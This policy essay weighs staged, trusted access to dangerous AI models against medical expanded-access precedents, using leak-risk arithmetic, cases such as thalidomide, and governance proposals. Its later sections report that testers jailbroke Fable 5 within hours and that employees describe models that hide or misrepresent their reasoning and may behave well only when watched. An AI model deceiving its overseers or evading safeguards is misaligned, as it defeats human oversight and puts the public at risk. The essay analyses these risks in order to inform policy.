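A patch is in effect a surrogate endpoint. The equivalent of a clinical endpoint would be fewer successful attacks, and nobody has shown that Glasswing has reduced them. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when a project releases a fix, whether or not users install it.

VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly recorded flaws, and takes this as a sign that the danger was overblown. Without a comparison group, however, the figure could equally mean that maintainers fixed the flaws before attackers noticed them, which was the purpose of the programme.

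Anthropic can't scan every open-source project at once, so it could draw lots among similar projects to decide which to scan first, as British researchers did to decide which patients received streptomycin. It could then compare how many serious flaws outsiders later find in those projects and in the rest.

### Did the right defenders come first?

Ee and Kraprayoon note that Glasswing's first members were mostly large American firms. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), from the Washington think tank IAPS, describes them as "a few major technology companies". These firms already had some of the world's best security teams, so they might seem a poor choice under the benefit rule.

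Mozilla used Anthropic's Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous model. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Both organizations have engineers who can fix their own widely used code.

Defenders' ability to repair flaws may matter more than the strength of the model they use. Within three weeks of a product launch in the spring, Anthropic's business customers had patched more than 2,100 flaws using Claude Opus 4.7, a model weaker than Mythos that anyone could buy. Open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws found by Mythos and other Claude models. The comparison is rough because the flaws probably differed in difficulty and the companies could start with easy ones. But the companies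 had paid staff working on their own code, while most open-source maintainers are volunteers who must coordinate each repair with whoever reported the flaw.

A hospital buys most of its software, so it usually can't repair a flaw even if a model finds one. It depends on the supplier for a patch, and then needs staff to test and install it without interrupting care. This caution is sensible, because in 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed computers at airlines and hospitals around the world. Giving the hospital Mythos would do little about its dependence on suppliers or its need for staff.

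It was therefore reasonable to start with the companies that write widely used software. The programme's next step was weaker, because hospitals and water companies benefit from those repairs only when somebody installs them, and many have equipment too old or specialised for the first partners to have examined.

### Triage, usable tools and distribution

Ee and Kraprayoon argue that the head start will go to waste unless governments use it to build up weaker defenders. Their model is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that paid for COVID-19 vaccines and helped manufacture them before anyone knew they would work. An equivalent for computer security would begin by deciding which defenders to help first.

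They suggest two ways to decide who gets access first. One is reach, which favours security companies and cloud providers that already serve thousands of customers. The other is consequence, which favours energy, water, transport and communications, where a failure quickly harms many people. Recovery time matters too, since engineers may restore a well-protected power grid within hours, but a damaged water plant could take days. Some shared components, such as open-source packages and the devices that connect private networks to the internet, also deserve early attention because so many sectors rely on them.

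The next step is to turn the model into a tool that the defender can use. A water company needs software that lists its equipment, finds the weak points and suggests changes that won't stop the pumps, not a general model that can write attacks. Ee and Kraprayoon want national laboratories to test such tools on digital copies of real control systems. They cite UPGRADE, an American government programme that is spending more than $40 million on tools to find and patch flaws in hospital systems. Governments could also promise to buy tools that meet a set standard, since security companies see little profit in serving small, scattered customers.

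The last step is distribution. Many hospitals and utilities would struggle to install even a well-designed tool, so Ee and Kraprayoon propose publicly funded engineers who work on site. They suggest a national service scheme to train more of these engineers, and want to offer similar help to allied countries. Banks and pension funds might contribute, because they would lose heavily from attacks on software they all use.

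The comparison with vaccines is weakest at this step. The same vaccine works for nearly everyone, but two water utilities may run equipment from different decades, so engineers would have to repeat some of the work at each site. That makes the plan more expensive than the analogy suggests. It also strengthens the case for public money, because companies are unlikely to do this work for customers who can't pay.

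Anthropic has since moved in this direction. In October, it conceded that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk" and announced a programme that provides defenders of power grids, water systems and transport with engineers, models and research on threats (Anthropic, 2026). Its partners include Dragos and Rockwell Automation, which know industrial equipment well (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*). Anthropic says it has offered models and technical support to more than half of US states, but the new programme is starting with a small group of providers to learn what works.

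The access rules now also let a security firm apply to use Claude on behalf of the weakest defenders. The firm's staff review the work before delivering it, and clients never use the model themselves. A rural hospital could benefit this way without hiring anyone, if it can afford the firm. Public money to help pay for such services would probably do more good than further free credits for organisations that already have security teams.

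### Biologists

OpenAI has extended the approach to biology with a programme called Rosalind Biodefense. The basic argument is the same as for software. A model that helps researchers design a vaccine might also help someone make a virus more dangerous, so the people who build defences should have it first.

Biologists need a much longer head start than programmers, though. A software company can patch millions of machines overnight. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine that December, almost eleven months later. Even at that exceptionally fast pace, an eight-month lead would have run out before the first authorised dose. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine fund, wants to cut the time to 100 days. If it succeeds, an eight-month lead would be long enough to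 authorise a vaccine, but probably not to vaccinate everyone.

Defenders also can't repair people in advance as they repair code. They can prepare for a family of viruses, but they don't know which member an attacker might choose or alter. The best early uses therefore help against many threats, such as detecting unfamiliar viruses in sewage, checking orders for synthetic DNA and designing vaccines that work against a whole family. For computer security, Ee and Kraprayoon recommend concentrating on capabilities that favour defenders, and the advice seems at least as good for biology.

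Biologists are in some ways easier to vet than open-source volunteers, because most work for an institution that can confirm who they are and what they study. But working for a reputable institution does not rule out malicious intent. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory. He died before trial, and a later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker would have passed almost any identity check. A biology programme therefore needs to monitor how approved users use the model. For the most dangerous work, it could run the model itself and give researchers only the finished designs.

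## Whether the medical model suits powerful AI

A cancer drug mostly endangers the patient who agrees to take it, whereas most of the people a leaked AI model could hurt will never apply to use it. This changes the calculation that justified early access for the severely ill.

### Counting the people outside

For one patient, early access is worth having when the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm to that patient. With a dangerous model, the developer must also subtract the expected harm to everyone else, which grows with the number of users. If each organisation has an independent chance q of leaking the model, the chance that at least one of n organisations leaks it is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With C as the cost of a leak to outsiders, access is worth giving when

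benefit > harm to users + C × [1 − (1 − q)ⁿ]

In a hypothetical example, each organisation has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking the model, a leak does outsiders 10,000 units of harm, and the users run no risk. The developer first admits the 50 organisations with the most to gain, whose work is worth 1,000 units to them and the people they protect. Admitting another 150 would raise the total benefit to 1,600.

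| Organisations | Benefit | Chance of a leak | Expected loss | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 4.9% | 490 | +510 |
| 200 | 1,600 | 18.1% | 1,810 | −210 |

The second stage fails because each newcomer adds 4 units of benefit and about 9 units of expected loss, even though the newcomers are as careful as the first 50. The size of the programme is therefore a safety decision when the model is dangerous. Drug regulators rarely face this problem, because treating one more cancer patient doesn't endanger other people.

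The developer could still help the other 150 organisations. If stricter security cut every organisation's chance of a leak to 0.04 percent, admitting them would be barely worthwhile. A better option may be to run the model for them and send them the results, as Anthropic does for open-source projects. If this gave them half the benefit of direct access and added no risk of a leak, the net result would be 1,000 + 300 − 490 = 810 units, more than at either stage in the table.

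The true chance of a leak may be well above 0.1 percent. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. If each of 50 organisations had a 0.1 percent chance of a leak, about one in 20 such programmes would have a leak. At 1 percent, about two in five would, and the expected loss from the first 50 users would be about 3,950 units, so even the first stage would fail.

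But this leak seems to have done little damage. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) reports that the group did not use the model for hacking, and that Anthropic said it was investigating access through an outside vendor's systems. Anthropic could shut out an intruder who was using the model on its machines, but it could not retrieve a stolen copy. A developer therefore needs separate estimates for unauthorized access and for theft of the model. It also has to include vendors in those estimates, since one careless vendor can undo the precautions of many users.

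### When a treatment endangers other people

A few medical treatments also endanger people who never take them. One is xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs or tissue into people. It could help many patients who would otherwise die waiting for a human organ. But pigs, the usual donors, carry viruses in their DNA, and in 1997 researchers in London showed that some of these can infect human cells in the laboratory. Transplant patients take drugs that weaken the immune system, which could give a pig virus time to adapt and then spread to the patient's family and other people.

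The FDA halted American trials that October until researchers could test for the viruses. In 2001 the US government issued guidelines asking recipients to accept lifelong monitoring, never give blood, and tell their close contacts about the risk. Hospitals are supposed to keep samples for 50 years. These duties are hard to enforce, because a patient can agree to monitoring before the operation and stop turning up five years later. The guidelines also give a patient's neighbours no way to refuse the risk.

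In 1998 Fritz Bach and colleagues argued in *Nature Medicine* that a risk to the public requires the public's consent, and called for a moratorium on animal-to-human transplants until the public had debated them. Regulators instead allowed small numbers of closely watched cases, and the results so far are fairly reassuring. A 1999 study of 160 people who had been treated with living pig tissue found no infection with the viruses that pigs inherit. In 2022 David Bennett received a pig heart in Maryland through expanded access and died two months later. His doctors found that the heart carried another pig virus, which their tests had missed, but saw no sign that it had spread to anyone else. Missing a virus in a single, carefully planned operation is a good reason to keep the number of early patients small.

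Thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in the 1950s, injured more than 10,000 babies whose mothers took it during pregnancy. Frances Kelsey of the FDA refused to approve it, but the American distributor had already given samples to more than 1,000 doctors, supposedly for research. *Certified Safe* (2024), a report proposing government approval for frontier models, counts 17 abnormal births in the United States. Several of the mothers had obtained the drug abroad, so loosely supervised early access accounts for only some of these cases.

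In 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy, but only through restricted distribution. Doctors, pharmacies and patients had to register. Women who could become pregnant had to use two forms of contraception and take pregnancy tests before starting the drug and regularly afterwards. Men had to use condoms. Pharmacies could supply only 28 days of the drug at a time, so patients needed a new prescription to continue. In Brazil, where controls were looser, doctors kept reporting babies harmed by the drug.

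AI developers could copy the thalidomide system's monthly check. Most trusted access programmes examine applicants closely once, whereas the thalidomide system repeatedly checks for the specific way harm could occur. A developer could make access lapse every month unless the organisation confirmed who still held an account and the developer found nothing suspicious in its own records. Monthly checks would work less well for AI than for thalidomide, which has one well-understood route to harm and a cheap test for it.

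Rivals also accused thalidomide's maker, Celgene, of using the safety rules to protect its market. Mylan, which wanted to sell a generic version, sued in 2014 because Celgene would not supply the samples Mylan needed for testing. The companies settled in 2019, and later that year Congress gave generic manufacturers a right to sue for samples. A company that controls access for safety reasons can therefore use that control against competitors.

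### Copies that nobody can recall

Users can change an AI model after its release, whereas a drug remains the same molecule even when doctors prescribe it for untested uses. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) explains that a company adapting someone else's model may make it more capable or weaken its safeguards, sometimes without meaning to. The original developer cannot foresee every change, and the company making one may know too little about the underlying model to judge the risk.

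Approving a model once is not enough. A developer could approve one organisation to use the model through a chat window and another to retrain it, deciding each case on its own evidence. It would have to decide again if either organisation wanted to connect the model to new tools.

Whether anyone can withdraw access depends on where the model runs. If it runs on the developer's machines, withdrawal is much easier than for any drug. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* recounts that the US government's June order to Anthropic covered only foreign nationals, but the company cut off every customer to avoid sorting them by nationality. By contrast, the FDA took 30 months to remove the drug Makena after proposing to withdraw it.

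A developer cannot withdraw a model after publishing its weights. In the dispute that Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) describes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stresses that the developer can no longer revoke access, improve the safeguards or prevent misuse. Supporters of open models value this lack of control because it means no single company can decide who uses them. Both sides are right about the facts, so the question is whether a particular model is dangerous enough for permanence to matter. Withdrawing a hosted model doesn't prevent all harm either, because users keep any attack code it has already written for them.

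### Is it better to wait or to try?

How quickly a developer should widen access depends partly on how people find out about harm. Economists have reached different conclusions by making different assumptions about this.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a faster-improving new one. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and an industry that has adopted it may be unable to go back. An industry should switch only when

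this year's gain > chance of disaster this year × chance of being unable to go back × loss from being stuck

They assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate however many industries use the technology. Waiting is informative because each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance of one. In their main example, the chance that a disaster will ever happen starts at 20 percent and falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without one. The example also assumes that half of the industries using the technology could not switch back, and that the damage would be one to five times their output. Under these assumptions, the best policy takes about 40 years to reach full adoption. If the new technology improves faster, it takes almost 60 years, because the damage grows with the technology's power.

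The 40 years also depend heavily on a less noticeable assumption in the example, that the new technology starts out no better than the old one and improves only 0.6 percentage points a year faster, so society loses little by waiting. This assumption poorly describes a drug for a dying patient or a model that can already find flaws no other tool finds.

Acemoglu and Lensman's result about the order of adoption applies more widely. A company counts its own losses from a disaster but ignores much of what others would lose, so it adopts the technology too early. The industries that switch first may even be the ones that endanger others most. They give the example of social media companies, which could profit from AI disinformation that damages democracy. They show that a regulator can improve on an unregulated market by letting low-harm industries adopt it first and holding back the others until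 the risk looks smaller. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) likewise concludes that an unregulated market is unlikely to handle AI's risks well.

Another remedy is to charge each user for the expected harm to others. In the leak example, the charge would be about 0.1 percent of 10,000 units, or 10 units per organisation. The first 50 organisations, which gain 20 units each, would pay it, and the next 150, which gain 4 each, would not. But the charge works only if users keep the benefit. A volunteer who repairs free software for millions of people keeps almost none of it, so someone else would have to pay the charge.

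In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) assumes instead that harm shows up only when people use the technology, and that more use makes it more likely someone will notice. Under that assumption, people learn nothing about harm by waiting to use it.

A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose a tool could be in use for two years. Universal use brings 1 unit of benefit a year, but there is a one in four chance that the tool is dangerous and also does 4 units of harm a year. On average the benefit and harm cancel out, so the tool is worth using only if people can learn whether it is dangerous. The table gives the best policy and its expected value over the two years. In the middle column, the chance of discovering a danger in the first year equals the share of people using the tool.

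| | Harm shows up only in use | A laboratory has an even chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| Release can be reversed | Release to everyone: 0.75 | Release now or wait: 0.38 |
| Release cannot be reversed | Release to half first: 0.19 | Wait: 0.38 |

Staged access is the best policy in only one of the four cases, when harm appears only in use and a release cannot be undone. In that case, waiting is better than staged access only if the laboratory has more than a one in four chance of finding the danger.

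Some effects of a frontier model are easier to test before release than others. A laboratory can measure how well a model breaks into computers, so a developer should find that out before giving anyone access. It is much harder to test in advance whether hospitals will install patches for the flaws the model finds. Gans similarly notes that laboratory tests work less well when the effects depend on how people respond. The first stage of access is therefore most useful for learning whether defenders can act on what the model finds.

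Neither approach is a safe guide to the worst risks, because both treat a disaster as a loss that society survives. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that their way of adding up gains and losses may not suit a risk of human extinction.

### Companies as kingmakers

In medicine the company decides whether to supply an unapproved drug, but a regulator judges the evidence. A frontier AI developer often does both. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security company that gets the best model early can find flaws its competitors cannot, so the developer's choice affects which companies succeed. Selective access also lets developers make money from a capability they consider too dangerous for general sale.

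Good and bad motives can lead to the same restriction. Anthropic designed Fable 5, its public model, to refuse to help develop frontier AI. It hid this limit from users at first, then disclosed it after protests but kept it in place. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* argues that the company's motive matters less than who gets to make such decisions. The dispute over thalidomide samples supports this view, because Congress did not need to establish Celgene's motives before giving rivals a remedy.

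The case for letting the developer choose who gets early access is that it knows the model best, sees how people use it and can act quickly. Government control has not been clearly better so far. Under the June executive order, a classified threshold determines which models the US government sees early. RUSI, a British security think tank, contrasts this with the European Union's AI Act, which also lets officials examine models, but on a published legal basis. RUSI asks who sets the levels of access, by what published criteria, and what an excluded organisation can do about it. Patients refused a drug by its maker also have few remedies, but they can read the company's policy.

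Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, made a similar complaint to Axios, saying "it's hard to build when there's a moving target" (*AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026). In the same article, Siméon Campos, who founded an AI start-up, warned that companies might tune their models to pass whatever tests the rules specify. Drug companies have shown that this is a real danger by choosing surrogate endpoints their drugs could improve.

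Independent evaluators depend on AI companies for access to the models they test, and they need deeper access as models become more capable. Yet RUSI points out that Europe's code of practice calls for "appropriate access" without defining it. Official evaluators can also come under pressure. In June, Transformer reported that the US National Cyber Director had asked the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing body, to stop publishing its assessments, but CAISI published one of a Chinese model in July.

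### Wider access with safeguards

A developer can reduce its power over who gets access by giving nearly everyone a safer version. OpenAI said in September that it would release its Astra model broadly and limit only the strongest hacking capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). This helps small defenders whom a selective programme overlooks, such as a town's only computer technician, who can use the model on the day it comes out without a contract or a sponsor.

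A vetting process may also deter defenders more than attackers. A commenter on the online post *Proposal* argues that attackers specialise in getting past checks, while defenders have other work to do and may give up on a long application. The commenter expects developers to trust mainly people connected to established organisations. The post's author replies that governments have long dealt with this problem through security clearances. But as the commenter notes, a clearance involves a detailed investigation of each person, far more than an AI company does when it approves an organisation.

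Wider access is risky because safeguards can fail too. Transformer reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) got past Fable 5's safeguards within a few hours, and within days came close to a method that would work for almost any request. Expert testers are more skilled than most criminals, but once one criminal finds a method, others can use it. Wider access is therefore a good choice when the restricted version would help defenders a lot and the full version would help attackers little more than the restricted one does, but a bad choice when a single failure could be catastrophic.

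### When rivals catch up

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, argues that restricting American models risks losing the race with China. A related objection is that restriction protects nobody once attackers can download a model that is just as good. In June 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of its model GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) finds the model's hacking skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. AISI got the same result on one set of tests, but on another measure it found GLM-5.2 closer to a model from November 2025, a gap of about seven months.

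A leak does less harm if attackers would soon get an equivalent model elsewhere. Suppose the 10,000 units in the leak example are the damage attackers would do over a year, spread evenly, before they could get one. If an equivalent appears after four months, a leak does only about 3,300 units of damage. The net benefit is then about 840 units with 50 organisations and 1,000 with 200, so the developer should proceed to the second stage. A developer should therefore admit more defenders as rivals get closer to matching its model, even if its own security has not improved.

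The head start is still worth having. Maintainers who fix ten flaws a month can fix 40 in four months, but only about five in two weeks. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, by two weeks after finding that the model was very good at hacking, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai planned to use the time to strengthen the model's safeguards, but users can remove many safeguards from a model they have downloaded.

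Open models help defenders as well. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI describes the models' risk of misuse as "persistent and irreversible", but also notes that users can run them privately, adapt them and rely on them without fear that the provider will shut them down. That reliability would matter to a foreign hospital that lost access to an American model in June.

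### Models too dangerous for anyone outside

Some people inside the leading AI companies think even selected users should not have the newest models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who say many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. The sources describe models that are hard to contain in tests and that hide or misrepresent their reasoning. Some employees think researchers can fix these problems, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

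If these accounts are right, they undermine the medical comparison more seriously than leaks do. Early access is based on the assumptions that a product does nothing until someone uses it and that a careful user is safer than a careless one. A model that deceives its users could do harm even when the users are an honest and skilful security team. Its test results would also be less reliable, since it might behave well only while researchers were watching.

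Keeping such a model inside the company leaves fewer places it could leak from, but the company's staff still use it. Mills reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most serious incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The expected loss in the leak formula is therefore above zero even with no outside users. The closest medical comparison is a laboratory that stores a dangerous virus. In 1978, Janet Parker died of smallpox after the virus apparently escaped from a laboratory in the building where she worked in Birmingham, England.

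Mills reports a suggestion that companies keep the model and sell products made with it, for example in science and mathematics. A biologist would receive a vaccine design without querying the model that produced it. This would preserve some of the benefit, but outsiders would learn much less about what the most capable models can do. This arrangement would make sense only if independent inspectors could examine the model inside the company.

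### Deciding who gets access before release

In *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, Kembery and Reed (2024) propose that each developer publish a responsible access policy. The developer would test what a model can do under each form of access, from a chat window to a full download of its weights, and assess different groups of users, such as governments, auditors, researchers and the public. For each combination, it would commit in advance to the conditions for granting or revoking access. Anthropic now does part of this with its published levels of access for security work.

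Such a policy would help prevent a repeat of Aduhelm, where the FDA changed the basis for approval after disappointing clinical trials. A company that has written down its conditions cannot change them quietly when a large customer asks for access. But it still writes the conditions itself, and Kembery and Reed admit that a wider release may be good for sales even if it helps criminals. They also warn that a policy nobody follows could weaken the demand for laws while changing nothing.

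The conditions for expanding access must include evidence that the first stage can produce. A first stage without incidents proves little. If each of 50 organisations had an independent 1 percent chance of leaking the model, the chance of no leak at all would still be 61 percent. Drug trials miss rare side effects for the same reason. Before expanding, a developer could instead require staged break-ins at the organisations that already have access, a count of accounts shared against the rules, and the repair of a minimum share of reported flaws. Setting these measures in advance would also keep the developer from searching for favourable evidence afterwards, as Sarepta did when it looked for a favourable group of patients after its trial had failed.

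### Public reports and independent selection

*Proposal* sets out a plan called the Glasswing Standard. AI companies and the government would agree on a standard group of organisations that get each new model two or three months early. Each organisation would regularly publish its view on whether the model was safe to release. At first these reports would only be advice, but they would provide a record of whose judgement had proved reliable. Later, the government could require most of the group to agree before a general release.

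Publishing reports is meant to avoid the failure of the American plasma programme, which collected many reports but could not show whether the treatment worked because it had no comparison group. Published reports would be clearly better than private impressions, but they would also need a comparison group. The early organisations should therefore measure the same things in the same way, including in similar organisations that are still waiting.

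The commenter's objection about power also applies here. A few months is a large part of the time before the next model arrives, so members could gain a lasting advantage over competitors. The author suggests rotating the membership. That would help, although the commenter doubts there are enough trusted organisations to rotate.

An independent panel, like Johnson & Johnson's for unapproved drugs, would be a better protection, because publicity and connections would count for less if it chose the members. A panel for AI access could score each applicant on how many people an attack on it would hurt, whether it can fix the flaws the model finds, and how well it protects the model. If several applicants scored about the same, the panel could draw lots, and those not drawn would serve as the comparison group.

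Unlike the drug panel, an AI panel would need the power to overrule the company on who gets access first, though not to force a release the company considers unsafe. It should also include people from outside the United States, since RUSI expects American control over access to push other countries towards open models or models of their own. Excluded applicants should receive reasons and be able to appeal.

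### Dates on which permission ends

Expiry dates would address the problem of Makena, which stayed on sale for years after its confirmatory trial failed. For AI, both access and restriction should expire. An organisation's access would end after perhaps six months unless it could show what it had repaired. The restriction on everyone else would also end unless the developer could show that the model was still well ahead of what attackers could download. This second rule would stop a temporary safety measure from becoming a permanent commercial advantage, which Mylan said had happened with thalidomide.

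Japan's government extended the deadline for HeartSheet when the evidence came in slowly, which suggests that setting a deadline is not enough. An independent panel would be less tempted to extend a deadline than the company that set it. The most dangerous models should stay restricted by default when the deadline passes, since a mistaken release might be impossible to reverse.

### Approval before training

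All these rules cover access by outsiders, so they would do little about a model that is dangerous inside the company. *Certified Safe* proposes a system that starts earlier. A developer would need the government's permission before training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. During training, the developer and the regulator would agree on a list of safety requirements and an experiment to test each one. The developer could release the model only after passing these tests, and would receive a document stating who may use it and what precautions must continue.

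This would prevent the kind of failure seen in medicine when sellers offer treatments that no regulator has assessed, such as the cell injections that blinded three women in Florida. Someone other than the seller would also see the evidence. It would not guarantee a good decision, since the FDA had full legal authority over Aduhelm and approved it anyway.

*Certified Safe* bases its plan mainly on US aircraft certification and acknowledges the difficulties. A company might secretly use an unapproved model for its own work. A threshold based on computing power might cover harmless models, and the rules could slow down useful ones. Nobody yet has a complete list of requirements that would show a model is ready for release, or reliable experiments to test each one. Aircraft engineers can draw on decades of crash investigations to write such a list, and they don't have to worry that an aircraft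 will behave differently during an inspection, as an AI model might.
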